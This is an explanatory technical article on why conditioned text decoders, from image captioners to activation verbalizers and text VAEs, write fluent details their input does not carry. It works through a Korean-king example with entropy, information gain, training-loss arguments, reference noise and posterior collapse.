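# How a text decoder's language prior invents details its input does not specify

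## What is a conditioned text decoder, and when does it invent content?

A conditioned text decoder is a program that turns an input into text, word by word. The input can be a photograph, a recording of speech, a sentence in another language, a brain scan, or a list of numbers from inside another AI model. The decoder combines information from the input with patterns it learned from a large body of writing. When the input carries little information, the decoder uses those patterns to fill in what is missing. The output stays just as fluent and often just as specific, so a reader who sees only the text can't easily tell which details came from the input.

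Engineers have long known this problem from machine translation and speech recognition. In a recent case from Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced a pair of language models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One describes the internal state of a third model in English, and the other rebuilds that state from the description. Anthropic's account for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), names wrong explanations as the method's most important limitation. In one of the researchers' examples, a description may claim that a text about a historical dynasty mentions a specific king of that dynasty when it does not.

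In a simplified version of that case, a decoder receives an input that specifies only that a passage concerns Korean dynastic history. The decoder writes, "The passage describes the reign of King Jungjong." Jungjong was a real king, and a passage on Korean history might well describe his reign, but nothing in the input indicated him.

### Writing one token at a time

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, work through an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network first computes a raw score for each word, giving 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the sum of the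 results. This gives 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program picks one word, appends it to the text, and runs the calculation again. If it picks "all", the most likely next word is "the", at 0.77. The program repeats these steps until it picks a special token that marks the end of the text.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "your" would come up about 15 times in 100. A setting called temperature changes these probabilities by dividing the raw scores before softmax is applied. Temperatures below 1 bring sampling closer to greedy decoding, and temperatures above 1 make it more random. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, while at 10 the four words are almost equally probable.

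None of these methods leaves a blank, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and some token always comes next. If the text so far reads "The passage describes the reign of King", most of the probability falls on names, and the program will write one. A low temperature produces the same name nearly every time and a high one produces more variety, but changing the temperature adds no information about the passage. The decoder could have avoided the name by writing something vaguer a few words earlier, such as "The passage concerns Korean royal history", but once it has written "King", it will probably give a name.

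The decoder also conditions each new token on the tokens it has already written. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a model that has to say who wrote *The Origin of Species*. It writes "Charles" first, which makes "Darwin" the most probable next token. An invented detail affects later text in the same way. Once the decoder has written "Jungjong", later sentences can build on the name, and the decoder may add dates and court officials that fit his reign. The details in a whole paragraph can then be consistent with each other but all depend on one unsupported name.

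### How the latent enters the calculation

A plain language model predicts the next token from the tokens so far. A conditioned decoder also receives a latent, a representation of its input that usually consists of one or more vectors (lists of numbers). The plain model computes p(next token | tokens so far), where the bar means "given", and the conditioned decoder computes p(next token | tokens so far, latent). The scores, the softmax and the loop work the same way in both.

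A language model begins by looking up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. Designers can easily feed in the latent by putting it where an embedding would normally go. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give their decoder a fixed prompt that asks for a description and contains one placeholder token. They multiply the vector to be described by a constant, substitute it for the placeholder's embedding, and sample the decoder's text at temperature 1.

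A prefix works in a similar way but takes up more of the decoder's input. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), a small network called an adapter converts one vector into 64 "soft tokens", which are vectors used in place of word embeddings that correspond to no word in the vocabulary. The soft tokens come first in the decoder's input, followed by a fixed instruction, and the decoder continues from there.

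In translation and speech recognition, the decoder usually attends to an encoder, a network that reads the input and produces many vectors, for example one for each token of a French sentence. The decoder attends to all of these vectors (University of Toronto lecture slides, 2026), mixing them with new weights before it writes each word. When it translates a French word into English, it can give most of the weight to that word's vector, then shift the weights for the next word.

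A latent can have a large capacity and still carry little information about a particular detail. The adapter's 64 soft tokens all derive from one vector, so if that vector encodes only "Korean dynastic history", expanding it into 64 tokens does not add information about which king the text mentions.

### The decoders in question

Several technologies fit this description. An image captioner writes a sentence about a picture from vectors that an image encoder computes. A speech recognizer does the same with sound, and a machine translator does it with a sentence in another language. A brain-signal decoder writes words from recordings of neural activity, such as scans of a person listening to a story. The encyclopedia article *Machine Translation* (2026) lists "output not licensed by the input", commonly called hallucination, among the risks of current translators.

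In other cases the latent comes from text. A text variational autoencoder has an encoder that maps a text to a latent and a decoder that rebuilds the text from that latent. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses one as the first stage of a larger language model. An embedding inverter tries to recover a text from the vector that a search engine or similar system stores to represent it.

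Finally, activation verbalizers describe what goes on inside a language model. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one position in a text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) defines verbalizers as systems that translate these internal representations into human-readable text. One example is the half of Anthropic's pair that writes descriptions. Another is the activation oracle, which takes an activation and a question and writes an answer (*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026).

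### Prior, support and invention

The language prior is the set of probabilities the decoder would give to words if it had no information from the latent. The decoder learns this prior from text, and it includes much more than grammar. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model trained to predict the next word also learns facts, such as who wrote *A Room of One's Own*, and lopsided associations, so that it tends to follow "The professor said that" with "he".

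The term comes from Bayes's rule, the formula for combining what one expected beforehand with new evidence. Older translation systems kept the two apart. In the "noisy channel" design that another set of University of Toronto (2026) slides describes, a language model scores how likely an English sentence is in general, a translation model scores how well it accounts for the French, and the program looks for the sentence with the highest product. A modern decoder holds both in one network, and nobody can simply read off the prior's share in a word. (The "latent prior" of Guo and colleagues is something else: a distribution over latents, from which their system draws when it generates new text.)

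The prior depends on the words already written. Before the first word, a decoder with no latent would give Korean kings almost no probability. But the one fact in the latent leads the decoder to write about Korean history, and once it has written "Korean history" and "King", the prior alone gives substantial probability to Sejong, Jungjong and a few others. The resulting sentence states the topic and the king's name with equal confidence, though only the topic came from the latent.

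A claim is supported if the latent contains enough information to establish it. Invented content is fluent output that the latent does not support, and writers on activations usually call it confabulation. Both terms apply to individual claims, because one sentence can contain both supported and invented ones. "The passage concerns King Jungjong of Korea's Joseon dynasty" makes at least three claims. The latent supports the claim that the passage is about Korea. Joseon is a likely guess because it ruled for about five centuries, but Korea had other dynasties and the latent does not contain enough information to tell which one is meant. The name Jungjong has even less support.

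Zhao and colleagues describe two ways a decoder can fail on a text about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards that gives the date and the host. The decoder might write only that "an award ceremony was held", or it might give a wrong date or host. Both are failures for someone who wants to recover the text, but only the wrong date or host is invented. The vague sentence omits details, though everything it does claim may be well supported.

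A decoder's claim can be true even when the latent does not support it. Suppose the passage names Jungjong, but the latent kept only the topic. A decoder that writes "Jungjong" is then correct by chance. It still invented the name, because a passage about Sejong would have produced the same latent and therefore the same sentence. A claim can also be supported by the latent but false, if the encoder makes an error and the decoder reproduces it.

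| What the latent carries | King in the passage | Decoder writes | Supported by the latent? | True of the passage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean dynastic history | Sejong | Jungjong | No, invented | No |
| Korean dynastic history | Jungjong | Jungjong | No, invented | Yes, by luck |
| Korean dynastic history, Jungjong | Jungjong | Jungjong | Yes | Yes |
| Korean dynastic history, Jungjong (encoder's error) | Sejong | Jungjong | Yes | No |

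Researchers can seldom apply this definition directly, because they can't read a vector as they can a passage. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, therefore have a judge model compare each claim with the source text. The judge labels a claim supported if the text states or implies it, contradicted if the text rules it out, and unsupported otherwise. This is a sensible substitute, but it classifies some cases differently from the definition. The lucky guess "Jungjong" counts as supported because the name is in the text. An accurate description of what the activation carries can count as unsupported. For example, a model halfway through a rhyming couplet may already encode the rhyme it is about to write, though that word hasn't yet appeared in the text. Lek and colleagues state that their measure assesses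 support in the source text, not how well an explanation describes the model's internal computation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, similarly calls explanations "plausible" rather than "true" because there is no ground truth for the underlying computation.

### Entropy and mutual information

"Enough information to settle" can be made more exact with two quantities from information theory.

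Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy. Suppose a passage is about one of four kings, Sejong, Jungjong, Yeongjo or Jeongjo, who are all equally likely. Two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the king, so the entropy is 2 bits. The entropy is lower if one king is more likely than the others, and zero if only one is possible. A claim about which king it is counts as supported if, once the latent is known, the remaining entropy is zero or below a small chosen threshold.

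The entropy has to be that of the actual passages, because a decoder's own probabilities can be a poor guide to it. A decoder trained on a lot of text about Sejong might give him a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three kings 0.01, which is an entropy of only about 0.24 bits. If the passages in fact divide evenly among the four kings and the latent does not distinguish them, the real uncertainty is 2 bits, and the decoder's confidence comes entirely from its prior.

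Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Suppose the latent also records whether the passage is set before or after 1600. Sejong and Jungjong reigned before that date, and Yeongjo and Jeongjo reigned after it. The latent narrows four candidates to two and reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1, so the mutual information between the latent and the king is 1 bit. A latent that records only "Korean dynastic history" is the same for all four kings, so its mutual information with the king is zero.

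That zero depends on the collection of passages. If we add four English monarchs, with all eight monarchs equally likely, the starting entropy is 3 bits. "Korean dynastic history" then rules out half of the candidates, so it carries 1 bit about who the monarch is. Two bits of uncertainty remain because the four Korean monarchs are still equally likely, so a decoder that writes "Jungjong" has still invented the name.

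## Why does a decoder write details that its latent does not carry?

Mutual information is an average over many passages. To explain why a decoder wrote "Jungjong" in a particular description, we need a similar quantity for a single word.

### How much of a word comes from the prior

Suppose a decoder has already written some text, the context, and is about to write the next word. With the latent, the word has probability p(word | context, latent). Without the latent it has probability p(word | context), which is the language prior. The information gain of the word is the difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities, so

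log p(word | context, latent) = log p(word | context) + information gain.

This equation is true by definition, so it holds for any decoder. It splits a word's log probability into the part that comes from the prior and the part that the latent contributes, which is the gain. With base-2 logarithms, the gain is in bits, and each bit doubles the word's probability. A gain of zero leaves the word at its prior probability, and a negative gain makes it less likely.

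*Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020) compares two models that learned to write short biographies, only one of which received a table of facts about the person. When the next word is a month of birth, the model without the table gives every month roughly the same probability. If the table lists the month, the other model gives that month most of its probability, which raises the month's log-probability by up to log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. If the table doesn't list the month, the gain should be about zero for all twelve months. A decoder that has already written "was born in" may well write a month anyway, based only on its language prior.

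By Bayes's rule, a word has a positive gain in a given context if the latent turns up more often with that word than it does in that context overall. Once the decoder has written that the passage is about a Korean king, a latent that records only "Korean dynastic history" turns up equally often whichever king it is, so the gain is zero for every king's name.

The gain can vary widely within one sentence. Suppose the decoder writes, "The passage concerns Korean dynastic history and describes the reign of King Jungjong, who ruled in the sixteenth century." The latent strongly raises the probability of "Korean". It does not raise the probability of "Jungjong", because the preceding words already contain all the information in the latent. The decoder then gives "sixteenth" a very high probability only because it has just invented the name "Jungjong".

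### Missing information

In the simplest case, which we can call missing information, the latent contains nothing about the detail. Take the same four kings as before, but suppose they are no longer equally common. Half of the passages that produce this latent concern Sejong, a fifth concern Yeongjo, a fifth concern Jeongjo and a tenth concern Jungjong. To get the entropy, we multiply each king's probability by its negative logarithm and add up the results:

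0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 1.76 bits.

This is a little less than the 2 bits for four equally likely kings, because Sejong is now more likely than the others. The latent does not carry those 1.76 bits, but the decoder still has to name a king.

Suppose the decoder has learned the proportions exactly. If it samples, it writes "Sejong" half of the time and is right in half of those cases, which contributes 25%. The other kings add 4%, 4% and 1%, so a sampled name is right 34% of the time. A greedy decoder always writes "Sejong" and is right 50% of the time, and no other way of choosing a name can do better.

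These errors add up in a longer description. If it contains three independent details with the same odds, sampling gets all three right only about 4% of the time (0.34 × 0.34 × 0.34). Even the greedy decoder gets all three right only one time in eight.

This decoder is perfectly calibrated, so when it gives a name a probability of 0.2, the name is right 20% of the time. But a reader who sees only "King Sejong" doesn't see the probability, and the decoder has invented the name even when it happens to be right.

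In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about language models in general. They show that the standard training objective pushes a model toward calibration, and that a calibrated model will make errors on facts it had no way to learn. In their analysis, a model that exactly matched an error-free training distribution would make no errors. But an exact match doesn't prevent errors when a decoder's latent is incomplete. The decoder in our example matches its training distribution exactly, and 66% of its sampled names are still wrong because passages about different kings produce the same latent.

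Each way of choosing a name has a drawback. The greedy decoder is right more often, but someone who read a hundred of its descriptions would conclude that every passage was about Sejong. Sampling gives a realistic mix of kings but gets more individual names wrong. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (2024) proves a similar trade-off for programs that restore damaged images. If their output is perfectly realistic, its uncertainty is at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem.

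*When Latent Geometry Is Not Enough* (Zhang, 2026), a small, single-author technical report, gives some idea of what is lost when a latent gets smaller. Its system turns short stories into vectors and then decodes all the words at once. In the easiest condition, the decoder's top choice was the original word 94% of the time with 768 numbers per token and 89% of the time with 256. In one example with the smaller latents, the decoder changed "a wide receiver got open in the end zone", from a football story, to "a brand wave got open in the end zone". It kept the sentence structure but lost the noun, and the error is easy to see. A decoder that writes word by word would probably have chosen a noun that fits the sentence, such as "running back", and nobody could have spotted the error from the text alone.

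### Outweighed information

Sometimes the latent contains evidence about a detail, but the prior points more strongly the other way. This is called outweighed information. Suppose an image captioner has to choose a color for a banana, and yellow bananas outnumber green ones by 9 to 1 in its training captions. The photograph shows a green banana in poor light. Green bananas produce a latent like this one five times as often as yellow bananas do, so the latent favors green by 5 to 1, but the combined odds still favor yellow by 9 to 5.

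Bayes's rule multiplies the two ratios. The odds start at 9 to 1 for yellow and end at 9 to 5, so the probability of "yellow" falls from 90% to 9/14, or 64%. The latent raises the probability of "green" from 10% to 36%, a gain of about 1.8 bits. The captioner has used all of its evidence correctly, and "yellow" is still the more likely word.

Counting pictures shows why "yellow" is the rational answer. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 banana pictures show yellow bananas and 100 show green ones, and that a tenth of the yellow pictures and half of the green ones produce this kind of latent. That makes 90 yellow pictures and 50 green ones. A captioner that writes "yellow" for all 140 is right 90 times, compared with 50 times if it writes "green". Since the latent doesn't separate the two groups any further, "yellow" is the best available answer, though it is wrong for this picture.

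All 50 errors are in captions of green bananas. A greedy captioner therefore has decent average accuracy but gets every unusual picture in the group wrong, and those are the pictures where a correct caption would have told a reader the most.

"Yellow" is the rational answer only if the prior fits the pictures. If the photographs come from a plantation where half of the bananas are green, the correct odds are 5 to 1 for green, a probability of 83%. A captioner that still used its 9 to 1 prior would write "yellow" most of the time, and this error would be avoidable.

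The latent also raises the captioner's uncertainty about the color from 0.47 bits to 0.94, because it is evidence against the color the captioner strongly expected. A latent can't increase uncertainty on average, but it can for a single picture.

### Unused information

A decoder can also get a detail wrong when the latent specifies it. If the latent clearly records "Jungjong" but the decoder writes "Sejong", the error is a case of unused information. A better decoder could write the correct name from the same latent, whereas no decoder could reliably name the king or the color in the two earlier examples.

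Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, found the same failure in Llama 3, an open-weight language model from Meta, when the input was ordinary text. They gave the 8-billion-parameter version the coded word "jogjefm" and asked it to move each letter back by one place in the alphabet. The model correctly listed the letters i, n, f, i, d, e, l, but then answered "infield", a more likely string than "infidel". It made this error even though the coded word fully determined the answer.

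In another of their tasks, the model had to combine the first letters of several words, and it was right only 12.8% of the time. Adding an instruction not to rely on prior knowledge raised accuracy to 46.3%. The instruction contains no information about the letters, so the model must already have had what it needed in many of the cases it first got wrong. Additional training of a single layer raised accuracy to 99.9% on answers that did not appear in that training. This result is a little harder to interpret, because the training may also have taught the model how to do the task. The same kind of training helped much less on multiplication and another task where the prior should matter little, which suggests that a good part of the improvement came from weakening the prior.

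The output alone usually doesn't show which of the three cases produced an error. If the passage is about Jungjong and the decoder writes "Sejong", the name may be absent from the latent, present only as a faint trace, or present and ignored. Researchers can train a second decoder on the same latents to check whether the name is there. If it recovers the name on passages it hasn't seen, the latents carried the information. A failure is less conclusive, because the second decoder may have missed the name too.

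### Two limits on what any decoder can do

Two standard results from information theory make the difference between missing and unused information more exact.

By the data processing inequality, a text that the decoder writes using only a passage's latent can't carry more information about the passage than the latent does. If the latent doesn't specify which king the passage named, a larger decoder can't recover the name, and neither can a second model that edits the first one's description. Running the decoder a hundred times and taking the most common answer gives "Sejong", which is the best guess the decoder could already have made.

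*Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) gives a practical example of this limit. Its method looks for invented names in a summary and tries to replace them with names from the source article. It could not correct some invented names because the article did not contain the correct replacement.

The inequality still allows a better decoder to recover unused information from the latent, and a decoder with a second input, such as the original passage, can use that too. General knowledge also improves accuracy on average. A decoder that always names Sejong, the most common subject, is right half of the time, while one that picks among the four kings at random is right a quarter of the time. But general knowledge only describes passages of this kind as a group, so the decoder can't use it to identify the passages about another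 king.

Fano's inequality sets a minimum error rate for any method of naming a detail from the latent. The minimum rises with the uncertainty that remains about the detail once the latent is known. With four candidates and 1.76 bits of uncertainty, it is about 48%, close to the greedy decoder's 50%. With four equally likely kings and 2 bits of uncertainty, it is 75%. A decoder with a latent like this one therefore cannot both name a king every time and be right almost every time.

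A decoder could still avoid the name by writing "The passage describes the reign of a Korean king." The latent supports that claim, and it would be true of every one of these passages.

### Why decoders don't write "some king"

Decoders could learn to write such sentences, but the usual training method does little to encourage this. Each training example pairs a latent with a reference, the text the decoder should produce from it. Training adjusts the decoder to make the reference more probable. The score, called the log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder gave to the reference, with no separate penalty for claims that the latent doesn't support.

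Suppose 100 training passages have the latent "Korean dynastic history". In 95 of them the reference names one of four kings, and in the other five it says only "a Korean king". A decoder that matches these proportions has an average loss of about 1.96 bits on this phrase. A cautious decoder that writes "a Korean king" 90% of the time and divides the remaining 10% among the four names has an average loss of about 4.84 bits, so training favors the first decoder. When we sample from them, the first decoder writes a false name about 63% of the time and the cautious one about 7% of the time, a ninefold difference.

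A decoder that never named a king would have an even higher loss. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, point out that the log loss becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to even one reference. The decoder therefore has to keep some probability on every kind of detail that references contain, including details that its latent does not carry.

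The decoder learns from references whose writers saw the passage but did not know what the latent would leave out. If the passage named a Korean king, the reference did too, even when the latent had lost the name. The decoder therefore learns how much detail people usually give about such passages, and it gives that much whether or not its latent can support it. If references became vaguer whenever the latent had lost something, the decoder could learn to name the king when the latent contains his name and to write "a Korean king" when it doesn't.

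Writing one word at a time can make a decoder more likely to invent details. Suppose 60% of references name a king and 40% say "a Korean king". After "The passage describes the reign of", a greedy decoder writes "King", because 60% is the total for all the names. It must then choose a name, and it writes "Sejong", the most likely one, which follows "King" 50% of the time. The full phrase "King Sejong" has a probability of only 30%, so "a Korean king" was more probable.

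The way people score models can add to the problem. Kalai and colleagues note that most popular benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, a model that has very little information about a date still does better to answer "September 30" than "Sometime in autumn". Our decoder would get half a point on average for naming Sejong and nothing for writing "a Korean king".

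### References written from more information than the decoder has

Researchers in summarization and data-to-text generation (turning tables into prose) have measured how often references contain facts that the source lacks. Much of this work dates from 2019 and 2020 and tested systems that are now old. The findings about the references matter more here, because anyone who trains a decoder on such texts faces the same problem.

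*Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) examines WikiBio, a collection that pairs tables of biographical facts with short reference biographies. One table gives the dates and places of a man's birth and death and lists him as a drummer. In the reference biography, he "was a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm". The table does not mention the band, so a decoder trained on this pair learns to name a band when a table lists a drummer. Crowd workers judged that 62% of the references contained information beyond the table. The exact figure is uncertain because the workers agreed only moderately about what a reader can reasonably infer.

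The same example shows how a scoring method can favor invention. BLEU, a common automatic score, measures how much a text overlaps with the reference. Dhingra and colleagues compared a sentence that falsely placed the drummer in the Grateful Dead with one that said only that he was a drummer. The false sentence scored 0.79 and the accurate one 0.71, because the false sentence's wording was closer to the reference.

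News summaries have a similar problem. Kang and Hashimoto read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a collection of news articles, and found that 35% of them required facts absent from the text the model receives. In one case, the text says that Microsoft is releasing a new operating system, and the headline adds "Thursday". A model that learns to give "Thursday" a high probability here will also have to make up days for other articles. The headlines with new facts had an average log loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for the others, as we would expect if the model could not predict the added details from its input.

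Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, compared reference summaries of BBC articles with model output. Each reference is the article's opening sentence, written by a journalist. For 500 articles, trained annotators marked every part of a summary that the rest of the article didn't support. They found unsupported content in 76.9% of the journalists' sentences and in 73% to 79% of the summaries from four models. This dataset is an extreme case, because the opening sentence often contains facts that the journalist had no need to repeat later.

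The journalists and the models added unsupported material about equally often. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true and did not check them. They did check the models' summaries and found that over 90% of the facts added from outside the article were wrong. The models had learned to include this kind of detail in a summary, but they lacked the journalists' knowledge of the subject.

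References can't explain all of the errors, however. The annotators also counted summaries that distorted information in the article, such as one that called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London when the article described him as a candidate. Such distortions appeared in 7.4% of the journalists' sentences and in 17% to 20% of the models' summaries.

There is also some experimental evidence that decoders learn from references to invent details. Filippova estimated how much unsupported content each WikiBio reference contained, in one method by comparing the two models described above. If a reference contains "a French writer" and the table gives the profession but not the nationality, the model with the table gives "writer" a high probability and "French" a lower probability than the model without the table does. This negative information gain suggests that "French" didn't come from the table.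 She sorted the references into five levels of noise and included each reference's level as a tag in the model's input during training. When generating new text, she always used the tag for the cleanest level.

Human raters judged 51% of the ordinary model's sentences faithful to the table. With the tags, this rose to 66% or 76%, depending on the method used to estimate the noise, and the sentences covered almost as many facts from the table. The tables and references were the same in both conditions. Without the tags, nothing marked which references stayed close to their tables and which went beyond them, so the ordinary model learned to imitate both.

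Other decoders can also learn from text that contains details missing from their input. A person who writes a caption sees the whole photograph, while the captioning model receives only an encoder's vectors for it. Similarly, if an activation verbalizer learns from descriptions written by a program that has read the full passage, those descriptions may contain names and dates that the activation never carried.

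## Why do decoders neglect information that the latent does carry?

Cleaner references won't help a decoder that has learned to write without using its latent. The best-studied example is posterior collapse, a training outcome in which the latent carries almost no information and the decoder writes from its language prior alone. Researchers described it about a decade ago in text variational autoencoders, where it is easiest to explain.

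### The price of using the latent

A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder and a decoder together. For each text, the encoder produces a cloud of possible latents with a center and a spread, and the program draws one latent at random from that cloud. The decoder then has to rebuild the text. Training minimizes the sum of two costs:

total cost = reconstruction cost + KL cost.

The reconstruction loss is the log loss on the original text. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the text's cloud differs from a reference cloud shared by all texts, usually a standard bell curve in each dimension. Designers include it so they can later draw a latent from the reference cloud and decode it into a plausible new sentence.

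The KL penalty also discourages the latent from carrying information. It is zero only if a text's cloud coincides with the reference cloud, and if that is true of every text, the latent is random noise unrelated to the text. Guo and colleagues note that, in their own text autoencoder, the average KL penalty is at least as large as the mutual information between texts and latents, so a latent that carries an average of five bits about the text incurs an average penalty of at least five bits.

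Suppose that a passage names one of our four equally likely kings five times. Storing the name in the latent takes at least 2 bits. Without the latent, a decoder that has no access to its earlier words would need 2 bits for each mention, or 10 bits in total, so the latent would save it up to 8 bits. But an ordinary decoder does have access to its earlier words. It needs 2 bits for the first mention and almost none for the other four, because it can copy the name. Its total is about 2 bits without the latent and at least 2 bits with it, so storing the name in the latent saves almost nothing.

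Using the latent therefore doesn't reduce the total number of bits for such a decoder, and any inefficiency in the encoder increases it. If the encoder uses 2.3 bits to convey 2 bits of information, the loss is lowest when the latent stores nothing and the decoder guesses, even though a sampled description then names the wrong king three times out of four.

Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, made this argument in general form. If the decoder is powerful enough to model the texts by itself, the average total cost is

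entropy of the texts + mismatch,

where the mismatch is the gap between the encoder's cloud and the ideal cloud that Bayes's rule would give for the same text. Encoders use clouds of a simple shape, which seldom match the ideal one. A decoder that ignores the latent removes the problem, since the ideal cloud is then just the reference cloud, and the encoder can match it exactly. Chen and colleagues concluded that in most practical cases a VAE with a strong decoder should ignore its latent even if training works perfectly.

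The usual explanation at the time was that training goes wrong. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) found that nearly all of their straightforward training runs ended with a KL term of zero. At the start of training, the latents are mostly noise, while the earlier words already help predict the next one, so the decoder learns to rely on the words. Once it stops responding to the latent, changing the encoder has almost no effect on the reconstruction loss. The KL term then pushes the encoder's output distributions to match the prior over latents.

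In this account, the decoder first neglects the latent, which then loses its information. By the end of training, the latent carries no information, so no replacement decoder could recover the name from it.

### What a collapsed decoder writes, and two early remedies

A collapsed decoder still writes fluent sentences, but they have no connection to the input. In *Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation* (2018), a VAE trained without KL annealing, a common countermeasure to collapse, produced nearly identical sentences from different sampled latents.

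Bowman and colleagues proposed annealing as one of two countermeasures. It multiplies the KL term by a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1, so that early in training the encoder can store information in the latent without penalty and the decoder can learn to use it. In a typical run, the KL term rose sharply at first, dropped sharply as the weight increased, and then climbed slowly again as the encoder learned to store information more efficiently.

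The other countermeasure, word dropout, weakens the decoder by replacing some of the earlier words with an "unknown word" marker during training. In the example of the five mentions, if the first four are hidden, the decoder has to get the fifth from the latent.

Their results on a standard collection of news text show how much the earlier words matter. The values below are in nats per sentence (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

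| Decoder | Plain language model, total cost | VAE, total cost | KL part of the VAE's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees earlier words | 100 | 101 | 2 |
| Sees no earlier words | 135 | 125 | 15 |

With a normal decoder, the latent carried at most about 3 bits per sentence, even in models the researchers had selected because they used their latents at all. Hiding every earlier word raised the maximum to about 22 bits but made the text much harder to predict. In another experiment, on fiction, the model trained without dropout turned two random latents into short lines of dialogue that both ended in "he said". Moderate dropout made the sentences more varied, but hiding all the earlier words produced strings such as "i i hear some of of of".

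According to *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022), annealing usually has to be combined with word dropout or early stopping, because otherwise the KL term still falls to zero once its weight reaches 1. This favors Chen and colleagues' explanation, because annealing alone should have been enough if collapse were only the result of a bad start to training.

Even a decoder that uses its latent may take only a sentence's general properties from it. Bowman and colleagues encoded "we looked out at the setting sun" in a model trained with dropout and decoded the mean of its latent distribution. The decoder produced "they were laughing at the same time", adding laughter that the input does not mention. The two sentences have the same number of words and a similar grammatical structure, and the researchers suggest that the latents recorded mainly these properties and the topic.

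Chen and colleagues limited what an image decoder could predict on its own by giving it only a small patch of neighboring pixels. On handwritten digits, the latent used an average of 19.2 bits per image, compared with 37.3 bits when the decoder received no neighboring pixels. The rebuilt digits kept their overall shape, but features such as stroke width sometimes differed slightly because the decoder had generated new, plausible local detail. On color photographs, the latents often left out part of the color, which is easy to predict from adjacent pixels. When the researchers gave the decoder only a grayscale version of those pixels, the objects in the rebuilt images became easier to recognize, since the color now had to come from the latent.

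*Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) points out that weakening the decoder is an awkward solution because it gives up some of the decoder's strengths. A text decoder relies on seeing the earlier words to write fluently.

### Training on correct earlier words

Most image captioners, translators and activation verbalizers are trained without a KL penalty. Using the latent therefore adds no penalty to their loss, unlike in the example of the five mentions, and a decoder that makes full use of it has a lower average loss than one that doesn't. Yet these decoders can still learn to rely too little on their latents, partly because of how training presents the earlier words.

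During training, the decoder predicts each word of the reference from the correct earlier words rather than from its own output, a method called teacher forcing. This makes training fast and stable, but the earlier words often reveal what comes next. If a reference names King Jungjong five times, the decoder needs the latent only for the first mention. For the other four, the latent adds almost no information because the name is already in the context. A decoder with some knowledge of Korean history can also predict his dates and court officials from his name. In a long passage, the latent may improve the prediction of only a few words, so the decoder has few chances to learn to use it.

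At inference, the decoder continues from its own earlier words, which may be wrong. If it writes "Sejong" at the first mention, the context then contradicts its latent. Training with teacher forcing never included such a conflict, so the decoder wasn't trained to resolve it, and the simplest continuation is to keep writing about Sejong.

A decoder that predicts each word well when given the correct earlier words (teacher forcing) can still fail when it has to write the whole text by itself. In *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders*, Pathak, Jain and Berg (2026) turned two small open-weight language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, into text autoencoders called LLMAE. They added a small trainable component to each model and varied its size. On Gemma, doubling the component's rank from 8 to 16 cut the teacher-forced loss on new documents from 0.083 to 0.012,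 but the share of documents that the model reproduced exactly by itself fell from 30.6% to 0.4%. On Qwen, both measures improved.

The teacher-forced loss measures how well the model predicts text after a correct beginning, not what happens after a mistake. Pathak and colleagues therefore chose all their settings by checking generated text. The experiment shows that a decoder with an excellent teacher-forced loss can be nearly useless at reproducing what its latent encodes. It doesn't establish that Gemma stopped using its latent after a mistake, since Gemma may have misread the latent instead.

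### Longer texts

The latent's influence may also weaken as the decoder writes more text. A decoder that receives its latent as soft tokens combines information from those tokens with information from the words it has already written. If it weighted every position equally, 64 soft tokens would receive 39% of the weight after 100 words and 6% after 1,000 (counting one token per word). A trained decoder can give the latent much more weight than that, but it has to learn to do so even as the number of words grows.

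Information gain can fall without anything being wrong, because the latent has less left to add once a description has correctly stated the topic. The fall is worrying when the latent carries a detail that belongs late in the text, but the decoder gets it wrong because its own earlier words suggest a different one.

Measurements fit this idea but don't prove it. Bowman and colleagues noticed that their VAE rebuilt longer sentences less faithfully. Pathak and colleagues tested an earlier system, the in-context autoencoder (ICAE), which compresses a text into soft tokens for a language model that was not retrained. On news articles of up to 1,024 tokens, ICAE got 14.7% of the words wrong in the first half of a document and 22.8% in the second half. The second half was worse in all three test collections.

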